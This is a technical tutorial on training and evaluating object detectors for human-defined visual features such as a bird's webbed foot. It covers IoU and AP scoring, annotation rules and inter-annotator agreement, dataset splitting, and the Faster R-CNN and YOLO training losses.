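# Detecting human-defined visual features with object detectors and checking them by location

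## What is a human-defined visual feature, and what does a detector report about it?

A human-defined visual feature is a visible part or property that people name and define before they train a model to find it. For example, a birdwatcher deciding whether a photographed bird is a waterbird might look for a webbed foot and a flat bill. A mallard has both, a tern has webbed feet but a thin, pointed bill, and a crow has neither. An object detector is a neural network (a program that learns its internal settings from examples) that takes an image and outputs rectangles, each with a name and a score. After training on pictures in which people have marked feet and bills, it can mark them in a new photograph.

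Researchers often call a visual feature a "concept". *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* (Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues, 2026) defines a concept very broadly, as a function that assigns every image a number from 0 (absent) to 1 (present). In practice, a feature often pairs a part with an attribute, as in "black beak" and "rounded head" from *Locality-aware Concept Bottleneck Model* (2025). The language model GPT-4o wrote the feature list for that work, and *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes several other recent methods that get their features the same way, from little more than the class names. Human-defined features instead come from people who know the subject. For example, someone who knows birds picks "webbed foot" because webbing is relevant to the question.

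The waterbird question is also a standard test in machine learning because a model can easily answer it for the wrong reason. The Waterbirds dataset consists of birds cut out of one photo collection and pasted onto backgrounds from another. According to *Just Train Twice* (2021), seabirds such as gulls and puffins and waterfowl such as mallards count as waterbirds, and every other species is a landbird. In the training images, 95% of the waterbirds appear on water and 95% of the landbirds on land. A rule based only on the background would classify 95% of the training images correctly, but only 50% of the test images, where each kind of bird appears equally often on water and on land. Water is a shortcut, a cue that usually appears with the feature in the training images but is not the feature. Researchers still use the dataset to measure reliance on backgrounds, as in *Automated Background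 Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026).

### One photograph, three outputs

Given a photograph of a mallard standing on a lake shore with its feet in view, a model could output a class label alone, a list of features, or a list of features with a box around each one.

A classifier is a model that assigns a whole image to one of a fixed set of classes, usually with a probability for each. For the mallard, its output might be "waterbird, 0.97". The classifier learns from image-level labels, which record that something is in the image but not where. *The PASCAL Visual Object Classes (VOC) Dataset and Challenge*, a paper by Everingham, Van Gool and colleagues on the long-running recognition competition they organised, describes the classification task as "is there an X in this image" and the detection task as "where are the X's".

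When a classifier outputs "Waterbird, 0.97", a person can check only whether the bird is a waterbird, and someone who already knew that would hardly need the model. The score could be based on the bird's foot or on the lake, and training does nothing to favour the foot. *Object Recognition*, a chapter of a computer-vision textbook, points out that a classifier is not penalised for using shortcuts, because training compares only the predicted class with the true one. If every training photo with grass and blue sky contains a horse, the classifier can use the grass and sky to predict "horse". High accuracy can then mislead people into believing that the classifier has learned to recognise the object.

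The best-known model that outputs a list of features is the concept bottleneck model (CBM), which first predicts named features and then predicts the class from those predictions alone. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, write it as ŷ = f(g(x)), where g turns the image x into feature scores and f turns the scores into a class. For the mallard, the output might be "webbed foot 0.94, flat bill 0.91, waterbird". With this list, a person can dispute a particular item, or overwrite it and see whether the class changes. When Koh and colleagues simulated such corrections, accuracy rose substantially.

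But the list doesn't include locations. Koh and colleagues used 112 attributes for their bird model and assigned them by species. If most crows in the data have black wings, every crow photograph gets the label "black wings", whatever the photograph shows. These labels don't tie the word to a region of the image. A score of 0.94 for "webbed foot" might come from the foot or from the lake, and the list doesn't show which. Fang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fine-Grained and Verifiable Concept Bottleneck Models*, make this complaint about CBMs in medical imaging, and *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn* (2021) reports that the learned concepts did not correspond to anything meaningful in the input.

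For the same photograph, a detector might output "webbed foot, 0.94, from (212, 340) to (268, 391)". A person can then check whether the rectangle encloses the foot. If it encloses a patch of ripples instead, the detector has made an error that the list would have hidden, since "this bird has webbed feet" is true in both cases. Catching such errors is the main reason to ask for locations. Some bird classifiers already use located parts. *PEEB* (2024) presents one that matches written descriptions of a bird's parts to the parts it detects in the image.

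A saliency map can also give a location, and it needs no boxes. It is a heatmap that estimates how much each pixel influenced a network's output. One common method calculates how strongly the class score would respond to a small change in each pixel, and colours the most influential pixels brightest. People can apply it to an ordinary classifier after training. But the map doesn't identify the feature responsible, so a bright patch over the mallard's legs could be due to the webbing, the orange skin or the waterline. Fang and colleagues add that Grad-CAM, a widely used saliency method, typically produces coarse and diffuse regions.

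A box predicts where a feature, such as a webbed foot, is in the photograph, whereas a heatmap estimates which pixels influenced the network's output. Anyone with the photograph can check whether the box is on the foot, but even a correct box does not measure which pixels led the detector to produce it.

People must draw the boxes used to train a detector. Fang and colleagues object that location annotations are costly and make it hard to extend a model to new features or datasets, and they propose a method that doesn't need them. This objection matters less if a detector needs few annotations. *Automated Background Swapping* used 287 hand-labelled masks to train a detector that separates bird from background across the whole Waterbirds training set. That number is encouraging, but finding a webbed foot is probably harder than separating bird from background, so it may take more annotations.

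### Scoring a box

A bounding box, or box, is a rectangle that fits tightly around a feature. Four numbers describe it, such as the coordinates of two opposite corners. Annotators draw boxes by hand, and the detector predicts them. Each predicted box has a confidence score, usually between 0 and 1, and the user discards boxes that score below a chosen threshold. The score ranks detections, but boxes that score 0.9 are not necessarily correct 90% of the time.

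To compare a predicted box with an annotator's box, researchers compute the intersection over union (IoU), the area that the two boxes share divided by the area that they cover together. Identical boxes have an IoU of 1 and separate boxes an IoU of 0. Suppose the annotator's box around a foot runs from (10, 10) to (50, 50), in pixels, and the detector's box from (20, 20) to (60, 60). Each covers 40 × 40 = 1,600 square pixels. They share the square from (20, 20) to (50, 50), which is 30 × 30 = 900. Together they cover 1,600 + 1,600 − 900 = 2,300, because the shared square counts only once. So

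IoU = 900 / 2,300 ≈ 0.39.

The usual threshold is 0.5, and the prediction fails.

Someone looking at the photograph might well have accepted the box, because it is on the foot and only 10 pixels too far down and to the right. It would have passed if it had been off by 7 pixels each way (IoU 0.52), but not by 8 (0.47). For a box 200 pixels wide and high, perhaps one around the whole bird, the same 10-pixel error gives an IoU of 0.82. Small parts such as feet therefore fail the same threshold for errors that barely lower the IoU of a large object.

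Precision and recall summarise performance over many images. Precision is the share of the detector's boxes that are correct. Recall is the share of the annotated features that the detector found. Both depend on the confidence threshold: a strict one usually raises precision and can only lower recall or leave it unchanged. Imagine a test set with four annotated webbed feet and a detector that outputs five boxes, in order of confidence:

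| Confidence | IoU with the best-matching foot | Correct at IoU 0.5? | Precision so far | Recall so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.81 | yes | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| 0.90 | 0.66 | yes | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 0.70 | 0.39 | no | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 0.60 | 0.58 | yes | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.30 | 0.00 | no | 0.60 | 0.75 |

*Object Recognition* describes the PASCAL procedure, in which each annotated box can match only one detection, so a second detection on the same foot would count as an error. Average precision (AP) is the area under the curve of precision against recall. Here each correct box raises recall by 0.25, and multiplying each increase by the precision at that point gives an AP of 0.25 × 1 + 0.25 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.75 ≈ 0.69. The fourth foot adds nothing. Benchmarks differ slightly in how they draw the curve. The mean AP over all features is called mAP.

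An AP score is hard to interpret without its IoU threshold. Suppose the box with an IoU of 0.39 lies on the one foot that no other box matches. At a threshold of 0.35, the detector finds all four feet before making any mistake, so its AP is 1. At 0.75, only the top box counts and AP drops to 0.25, even though the boxes are the same. The evaluation code for COCO, a large Microsoft image dataset, uses ten thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95. The documentation for EasyCV, a software library, reproduces this code. A high average over those ten thresholds is harder to achieve than a high AP at 0.5 alone.

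Rectangular boxes fit some features poorly. *Object Recognition* names long, thin structures and things without clear edges, such as grass, water and sky. A box fits a webbed foot or a bill well enough, but a box around a faint streak along a wing would contain mostly other plumage. Drawing a box also doesn't make a vague definition precise. Grebes, which the Waterbirds dataset counts as waterbirds, have separate lobed toes instead of full webbing, so someone has to decide whether "webbed foot" includes lobed toes before a detector's box on a grebe can be right or wrong.

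### The procedure in five steps

The whole method runs as follows for the waterbird question.

1. Name the features. People who know the subject choose "webbed foot" and "flat bill", and write down what counts as each.
2. Annotate a small set of images. Annotators draw a box around every webbed foot and every flat bill, and attach the name.
3. Train a detector on those images. This is ordinary supervised learning, in which a network adjusts itself to reproduce the annotators' answers; Lamarr Institute's *Object Detection* describes two common designs, Faster R-CNN, which proposes candidate regions first and then classifies them, and YOLO, which does both at once.
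4. Check the locations. On images that the detector did not train on, compare its boxes with the annotators' boxes by IoU, and look at the failures.
5. Use the detections. A person or a simple rule goes from "webbed foot here, flat bill there" to "waterbird", and the boxes stay available for inspection.

The fourth step needs annotated boxes on the test images as well, which people can easily forget when planning an annotation budget. In the fifth step, there are usually no annotated boxes to compare with, so a person has to check by eye.

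### Building with features and discovering them

All five steps build a model from features that people chose. A large neighbouring field studies trained networks to find out which features they already use. The word "feature" can cause confusion, because in much of that work it means a pattern inside the network that nobody named in advance.

Kůr and colleagues distinguish two questions. The first is whether the features are used to make the prediction or to analyse a finished model. The second is whether people specify the features or an algorithm discovers them. A CBM with expert attributes and a rule that works from a detector's boxes both use human-specified features to make the prediction. TCAV, a method from 2018, also starts from features that people specify, but uses them to analyse a finished classifier. For example, the user collects images with and without webbed feet, records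 the activity of one layer of the network for each, and fits a linear boundary between the two groups. The direction across that boundary represents "webbed foot", and TCAV tests how sensitive the waterbird score is to changes in the layer's activity along that direction. Network Dissection compares single channels of a network with regions annotators have outlined.

In discovery proper, features are named only after they are found. ICE, another of the methods that Kůr and colleagues describe, takes images of one class and breaks the network's internal activity into a chosen number of recurring patterns. A person then looks at the images and regions where each pattern is strong and tries to say what it is. It might be webbing, or a ripple texture that birdwatchers have no word for, which would be worth knowing. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) makes a similar point about predefined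 concepts, suggesting that a network with a more readable structure may be the better choice when the goal is to learn what a model has picked up, including things nobody listed beforehand.

Training a model directly on human-defined features works better when people know which features they want and need to be sure of having them. A network that learned only from class labels may not represent "webbed foot" in a form an analyst can read. Koh and colleagues tested this on birds by fitting linear probes, which are simple readouts of a network's internal activity, to a standard species classifier. The probes got 9.3% of attribute labels wrong on average, compared with 3.1% to 3.4% for bottleneck models, which had learned the attributes directly. A more flexible probe might have narrowed the gap.

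Building a detector for a feature cannot answer the discovery question about another network. Suppose a webbed-foot detector and a separate waterbird classifier both process the mallard photograph. The detector puts its box on the foot, and the classifier outputs "waterbird". Both outputs are correct, but the classifier may have relied on the lake rather than the foot.

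## How are features defined and annotated on a small set of images?

A detector learns whatever the annotated regions have in common, so a vague feature definition or a badly chosen set of images causes problems that are hard to fix later.

### Choosing the features

Many fields already have lists of visual features to start from. Birdwatchers have field guides that show the marks separating similar species, and dermatologists have checklists for dermoscopy, the examination of skin lesions through a lit magnifying lens. Where no list exists, someone can show an expert photographs and ask which part of each image decided how they classified it.

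Including difficult images in the set helps people refine a feature's definition. In *A Teaching Language for Building Object Detection Models*, Sultanum, Ghorashi and colleagues (2020) asked 12 people to explain a concept such as "bird's nest in use" to an imaginary learning system, first from memory and then with images in front of them. Participants started with general rules and revised them when they saw counter-examples. Eight other people taught "person riding bicycle" to a working prototype. One of them accepted a scooter with a seat as a bicycle but rejected the same scooter without a seat, and could not explain the difference.

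A feature is worth annotating if people can see it in the photographs, a box can follow its edges, and it is relevant to the task. Webbed feet have clear edges and are relevant, but a swimming duck's feet are usually under water, so "flat bill" is worth adding to the list. A dark eye is visible and easy to box, but it doesn't help distinguish ducks from crows because both have one. Three of the eight prototype users struggled to box background such as "greenery" and "road", and marked parts of it instead, such as a tree or a bike lane marking.

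Experts may also disagree about whether a feature is present. *Agreement Between Experts and an Untrained Crowd for Identifying Dermoscopic Features* (Kentley, Weber and colleagues, 2023) began with 31 features from an international consensus on dermoscopy terms. Twenty experts labelled 248 images, five to each image, and agreement was poor to moderate for all but 7 features. The researchers merged the 31 features into 9 broader ones, then dropped three that still had very poor agreement and too few examples. For the remaining six, the median kappa (a measure of agreement that is 0 at chance level and 1 when perfect) ranged from 0.30 for dots to 0.77 for vessels.

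Those experts only had to say whether a feature was present, and agreeing on where to draw a box is harder. Merging features also loses information, because "dots" now covers both regular and irregular dots, a difference that may matter for diagnosis. A small project can run a smaller version of the same test by having two people mark the same thirty images before anyone annotates the rest.

### Writing the definition

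The name "webbed foot" leaves many cases open, so annotators need written rules. A definition might look like this:

| Question | Rule |
|---|---|
| What counts? | A bird's foot with skin joining the front toes for at least half their length. The separate lobed toes of a grebe do not count. |
| Where does the box end? | It fits tightly around the toes, claws and webbing, and stops where the toes meet the leg. |
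| What if something hides part of the foot? | If some webbing is visible, box the visible part and flag it "hidden". If none is visible, draw no box. |
| What if the photograph cuts off the foot? | Box the foot up to the edge of the image and flag it "cut off". |
| What if there are several feet? | Draw one box per foot, even if the boxes overlap. |
| What if the annotator can't tell? | Draw the box and flag it "unsure", so that training and scoring can skip that region. |

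The rule about hidden feet is easy to break. An annotator who recognises a mallard knows that it has webbed feet, and may box the water where they must be. This would train the detector to detect feet where only water is visible. Labelling every crow photograph "black wings" because of the species is the same mistake.

Tschirschwitz and Rodehorst (2024), in *Label Convergence*, show how annotators disagree when the rules are unclear. Two annotators marked cupboards in a photograph from LVIS, a large dataset of everyday objects. One separated adjoining cupboards at the doors, while the other drew a single box around them. They also disagreed about whether to include a drawer. A sentence or two in the instructions would have settled both cases. In the same image, an annotator also mistook a window for a cupboard, an error that no definition would have prevented.

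Instructions can also change how many boxes people draw. *Quantifying Annotation Agreement in Object Detection with Optimal Transport* (Prokhorov and Kalinin, 2026) compares two sets of acne annotations for the same collection of facial photographs. The original set has 18,983 boxes on 1,457 images, about 13 per image. Another team told its experts to mark more lesions, and they drew 32,443 boxes on 1,204 images, about 27 per image. That team had also removed low-quality images, which may account for some of the increase. Even so, detectors trained on the two sets would learn quite different criteria for what counts as a lesion.

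### Marking every instance

Standard detector training assumes that any region without a box is background, as Yang, Liang and Carin (2020) explain in *Object Detection as a Positive-Unlabeled Problem*. If a photograph shows four webbed feet and the annotator marks only three, the detector loses one example and is also trained to treat the fourth foot as background.

Missing a feature during annotation is harmful because it trains the detector not to recognise that feature, and the penalty grows with the detector's confidence. For each region, a common training loss is −ln(p), where p is the probability that the detector gives to the answer that the annotations treat as correct. For example, suppose the detector gives an unmarked foot a probability of 0.9 for "webbed foot" and 0.1 for "background". If the annotator had marked the foot, the loss would be −ln(0.9) ≈ 0.1. Because the annotator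 missed it, "background" counts as correct and the loss is −ln(0.1) ≈ 2.3, about twenty times as large.

Tschirschwitz and Rodehorst cite a PASCAL VOC experiment in which leaving 20% of the objects unmarked during training lowered mAP from about 70% to 65%. In *Solving Missing-Annotation Object Detection with Background Recalibration Loss* (2020), Zhang, Chen and colleagues describe Faster R-CNN as more robust to missing boxes than one-stage detectors such as YOLO. *Soft Sampling for Robust Object Detection* (2018) traces most of the harm in Faster R-CNN to the stage that classifies candidate regions, because good candidates include the objects that annotators missed.

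To reduce the damage from missing boxes, *SparseDet* (2022) changes the training procedure to treat regions that resemble objects but match no box as unlabelled instead of as background. This is useful when a dataset is too large to mark completely, but with 300 photographs it is simpler to have someone check them again for missed feet. The test images need the same check, because a correct detection on an unmarked foot counts as an error.

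### Images that lack the feature or break its context

A detector gets many negative examples without extra work, because everything outside the boxes counts as background. In a photograph of a mallard on a lake shore, most of the water lies outside the boxes, so the detector can't do well by labeling all water "webbed foot". An ordinary classifier isn't told which parts of the image are background, so it could learn to use water as a sign of webbed feet.

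The detector can still use the water in a subtler way. If every foot near water in the training set is webbed and every foot on grass is not, the detector can find feet by their shape and then use the surroundings to decide whether they are webbed. To prevent this, the training set needs all four combinations:

| | Near water | Away from water |
|---|---|---|
| Webbed feet | Mallard on a lake shore | Mallard on a lawn |
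| Feet without webbing | Crow drinking at the water's edge | Crow on a lawn |

Someone has to look for the unusual combinations, because an ordinary collection will contain few of them. If 100 waterbird photographs had the same proportions as the Waterbirds training set, only five would show the bird on land.

Some images should contain no webbed feet, and the most useful of these show things the detector could mistake for a webbed foot, such as a fallen leaf with pointed lobes. One person who tried Sultanum and colleagues' prototype wanted to tell it that "unicycles are not bicycles". An ordinary detector can't take that sentence as input, but training it on photographs of unicycles with no boxes around them has much the same effect. Some training software skips images without boxes unless the user changes a setting, so it's worth checking that these photographs are used.

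### Measuring agreement between annotators

Even with good rules, two people will draw different boxes. To measure how far they agree, someone must first work out which box from one annotator corresponds to which box from the other. Tschirschwitz and Rodehorst (2026), in *KαLOS finds Consensus*, match boxes mainly by overlap and then compare the names. If only one annotator drew a box somewhere, the other's answer for that place is "no object". They summarise the result with Krippendorff's alpha:

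α = 1 − D_o / D_e

Here D_o is the share of places where the annotators disagree, and D_e is the share expected if their answers were paired at random. Suppose two annotators mark webbed feet and flat bills, and their boxes fall in ten places. They agree on four feet and four bills, but each also draws one box that the other doesn't, one around a foot and one around a bill. So D_o is 0.2. Their 20 answers consist of nine "foot", nine "bill" and two "no object", and two answers drawn at random would differ with probability

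D_e = 1 − (9 × 8 + 9 × 8 + 2 × 1) / (20 × 19) ≈ 0.62.

This gives α ≈ 0.68. Tschirschwitz and Rodehorst follow the convention that 0.6 or more is substantial agreement and 0.8 or more is near-perfect.

Alpha can mislead when there is only one feature. If all ten places had been feet, 18 of the 20 answers would be "foot", so randomly paired answers would usually agree and α would be about −0.06, even though the annotators matched on eight of the ten feet. The share of matched boxes is easier to interpret in that case. Prokhorov and Kalinin add that a fixed IoU threshold hides how far apart two boxes are. When they shifted boxes by increasing amounts, average IoU tracked the change almost perfectly (rank correlation 0.993), while a score based on thresholded matches tracked it less closely (0.790). Reporting average IoU beside the match rate is therefore an easy improvement.

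Agreement among experts can be low. Wong, Magaki and colleagues (2023), in *Learning fast and fine-grained detection of amyloid neuropathologies from coarse-grained expert labels*, had four neuropathology experts box two kinds of protein deposit on 200 images of brain tissue: cored plaques and cerebral amyloid angiopathy (CAA), which affects blood vessels. At an IoU of 0.5, average agreement was 0.43 for plaques and 0.33 for CAA. One expert marked 370 plaques and another marked 121.

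Disagreement among experts limits how well a detector can score against them. Wong and colleagues scored each expert's boxes against the other experts' boxes, as if they were a detector's output. The average AP was 0.64 for plaques and 0.51 for CAA. Their detector also scored 0.64 for plaques, so it agreed with the experts about as well as they agreed with one another. The experts disagreed too much for any set of boxes to score 0.95 against all four of them, which is why 0.64 alone could make the detector look worse than it was.

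*Label Convergence* applies the same reasoning to larger datasets. When Tschirschwitz and Rodehorst scored one LVIS annotator's boxes against another's, they estimated an mAP of 0.63 to 0.68, averaged over the strict range of IoU thresholds. One of the best detectors at the time scored 0.67. For chest X-rays marked by radiologists, they estimated 0.44 to 0.50 at the looser IoU threshold of 0.4. This estimate is less certain because they had to convert it from alpha.

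They call this an upper bound, but detectors can exceed it. Wong and colleagues' detector scored 0.75 for CAA, well above the experts' 0.51. A detector can learn the habits of whoever drew most of the boxes, as Tschirschwitz and Rodehorst acknowledge. It also has an advantage under AP because it can rank its boxes by confidence, which human annotators usually don't do.

If one person draws every box, there is no way to see where annotators would disagree, and a high score may only mean that the detector has copied that person's habits. At least two people should therefore annotate the test images. They can discuss their differences or, with more annotators, follow Wong and colleagues, who built a consensus set from the objects that at least two of four experts had marked independently. Small features, such as feet, need the most attention, because in the datasets that Tschirschwitz and Rodehorst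 analysed, the boxes that only one annotator drew tended to be smaller than the ones that matched.

### The cost of boxes and how to reduce it

Papadopoulos, Uijlings and colleagues (2016), in *We don’t need no bounding-boxes*, cite 26 seconds to draw one box for the ImageNet competition, or 42 seconds with quality control. At 42 seconds each, 300 photographs with two feet and a bill would take

300 × 3 × 42 s = 37,800 s = 10.5 hours.

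One or two people can annotate a small set of images in a few days. The workload becomes a serious problem when there are dozens of features, the images are crowded, or only a few busy specialists can recognise the feature. Pretraining on other images reduces the number of boxes needed, and there are several ways to reduce the work each box takes.

One option is to replace some of the experts with non-specialists. Kentley and colleagues also collected labels through an app from a crowd of mostly students and other non-specialists, excluding anyone who got fewer than 83% of the check questions right. The crowd's median agreement with a simulated average expert ranged from a kappa of 0.71 to 0.84 across the six features. These labels covered only whether a feature was present, so a project that needs boxes would have to test how well its crowd draws them.

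Active selection reduces the number of images that people must annotate. Annotators mark a first batch, and the detector trains on it. A program then picks the images from which the detector would probably learn most, such as those where its scores are least certain, and the annotators mark these next. Papadopoulos and colleagues judged the savings in earlier work to be moderate because people still had to draw many boxes. In one project, they had to draw them for about a third of the training images. The selected images are also unusually hard, so they make a poor test set.

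Papadopoulos and colleagues had annotators check boxes instead of drawing them. An algorithm starts from image-level labels and guesses one box per class in each image. Annotators press one key if the box is correct (an IoU of at least 0.5 with the box they would have drawn) and another if it is wrong. The detector then retrains on the accepted boxes. In the remaining images, the program discards every candidate box that overlaps heavily with a rejected one and proposes the best one left. The cycle repeats, and each check takes 1.6 seconds on average.

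They tested this on 3,550 images of 20 everyday classes, with five annotators. The initial guesses were right 43% of the time, and after 5.8 hours of checking, 83% were. A detector trained on the accepted boxes reached an mAP of 45%, compared with 51% for one trained on hand-drawn boxes, which would have taken 33 to 53 hours to draw. A detector trained on only 5.8 hours of hand-drawn boxes reached 30% to 33%. They also asked annotators what was wrong with each rejected box. This needed fewer checks, but each took longer, and the total rose to 7.7 hours for the same mAP.

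The scheme works better for large objects than for small features such as webbed feet. Almost half of the annotators' errors came from objects that filled less than 10% of the image. It also produces only one box per class per image, so a bird's other foot would stay unmarked. In a separate test on everyday objects with hand-drawn boxes, using one box per class instead of all of them lowered mAP only from 57% to 55%. The loss could be larger for a feature that nearly always comes in pairs.

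The detectors in that study are now old, but people still save time by checking or correcting boxes that a program proposes. Wong and colleagues trained their detector without hand-drawn boxes, using rough outlines that conventional image-processing software had produced and experts had already labelled by type. *Rapid Object Annotation* (2024) reports about 0.75 good boxes per second, compared with 0.14 for an earlier click-based method. That tool works on sequences of frames, where an object moves little from one image to the next, so separate photographs will probably take longer. Text-prompted detectors, which search for whatever a phrase describes, can now also propose boxes.

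### Splitting the images

A project needs a training set, a validation set for choosing settings such as the confidence threshold, and a test set that nobody uses until the end. Photographs often come in groups, so a random split can put photographs from the same group in both the training and test sets. For example, a collection of 300 photographs might show 60 birds, with five photographs of each taken seconds apart. If 80% go into training at random, the chance that the training set contains another photograph of the same bird as a given test photograph is about 1 − 0.2⁴, or 99.8%. The detector could then score well by memorizing particular birds and backgrounds.

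Assigning whole groups of related images to the same set avoids this. All photographs of one bird go into the same set, as do all scans of one patient or all frames of one video. Photographs of different birds on the same lake shore should also stay together. This requires a record of where each image came from, which is easy to keep during collection but hard to reconstruct afterwards. Edited copies, such as crops or mirror images, must stay with their originals.

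Which group to hold out of training depends on what the detector is for. Wong and colleagues took their 200 test images from people whose tissue was not in the training data, which tests whether the detector works on new individuals. To test whether it works at a new hospital, they would have had to keep all images from one hospital out of training.

When photographs are grouped by bird, a test set of 12 birds with five photographs each has 60 images but is much closer to 12 independent cases. If a feature is rare, all its examples may also end up on one side of the split. A small project can deal with both problems by dividing the birds into five groups and training five times, each time testing on the group left out. Every bird is then used for testing once, and the spread of the five scores roughly shows how much the result depends on which birds were in the test set.

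## How do Faster R-CNN and YOLO learn the annotated features?

Training compares each network's output with the annotators' boxes, calculates a number for the error, called the loss, and adjusts the network's internal settings, called weights, to reduce the loss. The two networks differ in how they get from an image to a list of boxes.

For example, a training photograph of a mallard might be 1,000 pixels wide and 600 high, with one foot in view. If the annotator's box around the foot runs from (210, 340) to (270, 390), it is 60 pixels wide and 50 high, with its centre at (240, 365).

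### Faster R-CNN: propose regions, then name them

*Faster R-CNN* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2015) describes a network with two stages that share their first layers. These layers slide small filters over the image and record where each pattern occurs. They produce a feature map, a grid in which each cell holds a few hundred numbers describing the image around one position. The "features" here are patterns inside the network, not human-defined features. Neighbouring cells are 16 pixels apart, so the photograph becomes a grid of about 60 × 40 cells, and the foot covers only about 4 × 3 of them.

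The first stage, the region proposal network, finds regions that probably contain an annotated feature, without classifying the feature. At each cell, it starts from nine anchors, which are reference boxes in three sizes and three proportions, for a total of about 20,000 anchors (60 × 40 × 9). For each anchor, the network outputs a probability that it contains a feature and four adjustments that would move and resize it to fit the feature.

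To train this stage, the software labels each anchor by its overlap (IoU) with the annotated boxes. An anchor is positive if its IoU with an annotated box is above 0.7, and negative if its IoU with every annotated box is below 0.3. Training ignores the remaining anchors.

The mallard's foot is too small for this rule. The smallest anchors cover 128 × 128 = 16,384 square pixels and the foot's box covers 3,000, so even an anchor that contains the whole box has an IoU of only 3,000 / 16,384 ≈ 0.18. For such cases, Ren and colleagues add a second rule that the anchor or anchors with the highest IoU for an annotated box are positive, however low that IoU is. They expected to need this rule only rarely, but with small features it could apply to nearly every box.

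The second rule doesn't fully solve the problem. A neighbouring anchor that covers nine tenths of the foot has an IoU of 0.16 and counts as negative, so the network is trained on almost the same view with opposite labels. Adding smaller anchors helps. A 64 × 64 anchor centred at (248, 360) has an IoU of 0.61 with the foot, and its nearest neighbours mostly fall in the ignored range. Ren and colleagues didn't tune their anchor sizes to any dataset, so there is good reason to change them for a project with small features.

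Suppose the 128 × 128 anchor centred at (248, 360) is positive. The correct adjustments are the shift of the centre, as a fraction of the anchor's size, and the logarithm of the change in size:

- horizontal shift: (240 − 248) / 128 ≈ −0.06
- vertical shift: (365 − 360) / 128 ≈ 0.04
- width: ln(60 / 128) ≈ −0.76
- height: ln(50 / 128) ≈ −0.94

The loss adds a classification error and a box error. In slightly simplified notation,

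L = (1/N_cls) Σ L_cls(pᵢ, yᵢ) + λ (1/N_box) Σ yᵢ L_box(tᵢ, gᵢ)

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| i | The number of the anchor; Σ adds up over the anchors |
| pᵢ | The predicted probability that anchor i contains a feature |
| yᵢ | The label: 1 for a positive anchor, 0 for a negative one |
| L_cls | Minus the logarithm of the probability given to the correct answer |
| tᵢ | The four predicted adjustments |
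| gᵢ | The four correct adjustments, as calculated above |
| L_box | The box error, added up over the four adjustments |
| N_cls, N_box | Scaling constants: 256 sampled anchors, and about 2,400 grid positions |
| λ | The weight of the box error, set to 10 |

For each adjustment, L_box is half the squared error if the error is below 1, and the error minus 0.5 otherwise. This keeps a few very wrong boxes from dominating training. If an untrained network leaves the example anchor unchanged, all four predicted adjustments are 0 and L_box ≈ 0.73. Almost all of that comes from the width and height, because the anchor is already nearly centred on the foot. The factor yᵢ removes the box error for negative anchors, which have no correct box.

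With λ = 10, the box error has a weight of 10 / 2,400 = 1/240, close to the 1/256 for classification. In Ren and colleagues' tests, varying λ from 1 to 100 changed mAP by only about one point. The 256 anchors are a random sample from one image, with at most half of them positive. In a photograph with one small foot, most of the sampled anchors will cover water, plumage and shore.

The second stage classifies each proposal as one of the named features or as "background". After removing near-duplicates, the first stage passes on about 2,000 regions during training and as few as 300 when the detector is in use. For each region, the network divides the matching part of the feature map into a fixed grid, such as 7 × 7, and keeps the largest value in each cell. *Fast R-CNN* (Girshick, 2015) introduced this step, called region-of-interest pooling. Further layers output a probability for each feature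 name and for "background", plus four box adjustments for each feature name. A detector for webbed feet and flat bills would output three probabilities and eight adjustments per region.

In training, Girshick labels a region "webbed foot" if its IoU with an annotated foot is at least 0.5, and "background" if its best IoU with any annotated box is between 0.1 and 0.5. The loss for one region is

L = −ln(p_u) + λ [u ≥ 1] L_box(t_u, v)

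Here u is the number of the correct name, with 0 for background, and p_u is the probability the network assigns to that name. The bracket [u ≥ 1] is 1 for a feature and 0 for background, so background regions have no box error. The predicted box adjustments for the correct name are t_u, the correct adjustments are v, and λ is 1. If a region fits the foot and the network assigns "webbed foot" a probability of 0.8, the classification error is −ln(0.8) ≈ 0.22.

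With these settings, the second stage trains only on background that slightly overlaps an annotated box, so the first stage has to learn to reject open water. Both losses adjust the shared layers. Ren and colleagues trained the two stages in turn, but found that training them together gave similar results in 25% to 50% less time.

### YOLO: one grid, one pass

*You Only Look Once* (Redmon, Divvala and colleagues, 2015) removes the separate proposals. Its network resizes every image to 448 × 448 pixels and divides it into a 7 × 7 grid, with cells 64 pixels wide. The resizing moves the centre of the mallard's foot to about (108, 273), in the second column and fifth row, and only that cell learns to detect the foot.

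Each cell predicts two boxes and one set of probabilities for the feature names. A box consists of five numbers. For the mallard's foot, the correct values are:

| Number | Meaning | Correct value |
|---|---|---|
| x | Horizontal position of the centre within the cell | 0.68 |
| y | Vertical position of the centre within the cell | 0.26 |
| w | Width as a share of the image | 60 / 1,000 = 0.06 |
| h | Height as a share of the image | 50 / 600 ≈ 0.08 |
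| C | Confidence | The IoU between the predicted box and the annotated one |

In a cell without a feature, the correct confidence is 0. The probability of each name is conditional on the cell containing a feature, so the final score is that probability multiplied by the box's confidence. For example, a box with a confidence of 0.8 in a cell where "webbed foot" has a probability of 0.9 scores 0.72. With two possible features, the output is 7 × 7 × (2 × 5 + 2) = 588 numbers.

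Only one of the cell's two boxes, whichever currently has the higher IoU with the foot, trains to match it. This leads the two boxes to specialise in different sizes and shapes. Writing predictions with a hat and correct values without one, the loss is

L = 5 Σ_match [(x − x̂)² + (y − ŷ)²]
 + 5 Σ_match [(√w − √ŵ)² + (√h − √ĥ)²]
 + Σ_match (C − Ĉ)²
 + 0.5 Σ_rest (C − Ĉ)²
 + Σ_cells Σ_names (p − p̂)²

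Σ_match sums over boxes matched to an annotation, and Σ_rest sums over all other boxes. The last line sums the errors in the probability p of each name, but only for cells that contain a feature's centre. The five lines measure errors in position, size, confidence where there is a feature, confidence where there isn't, and the name.

The mallard photograph has one matched box and 97 others. Without the weights of 5 and 0.5, the 97 boxes would push the network towards predicting no features. The square roots make an error in a small box add more loss than the same error in a large one. Predicting a width of 0.08 instead of 0.06 adds about nine times as much loss as predicting 0.62 instead of 0.60. Redmon and colleagues call this only a partial correction, because the same error also lowers a small box's IoU much more.

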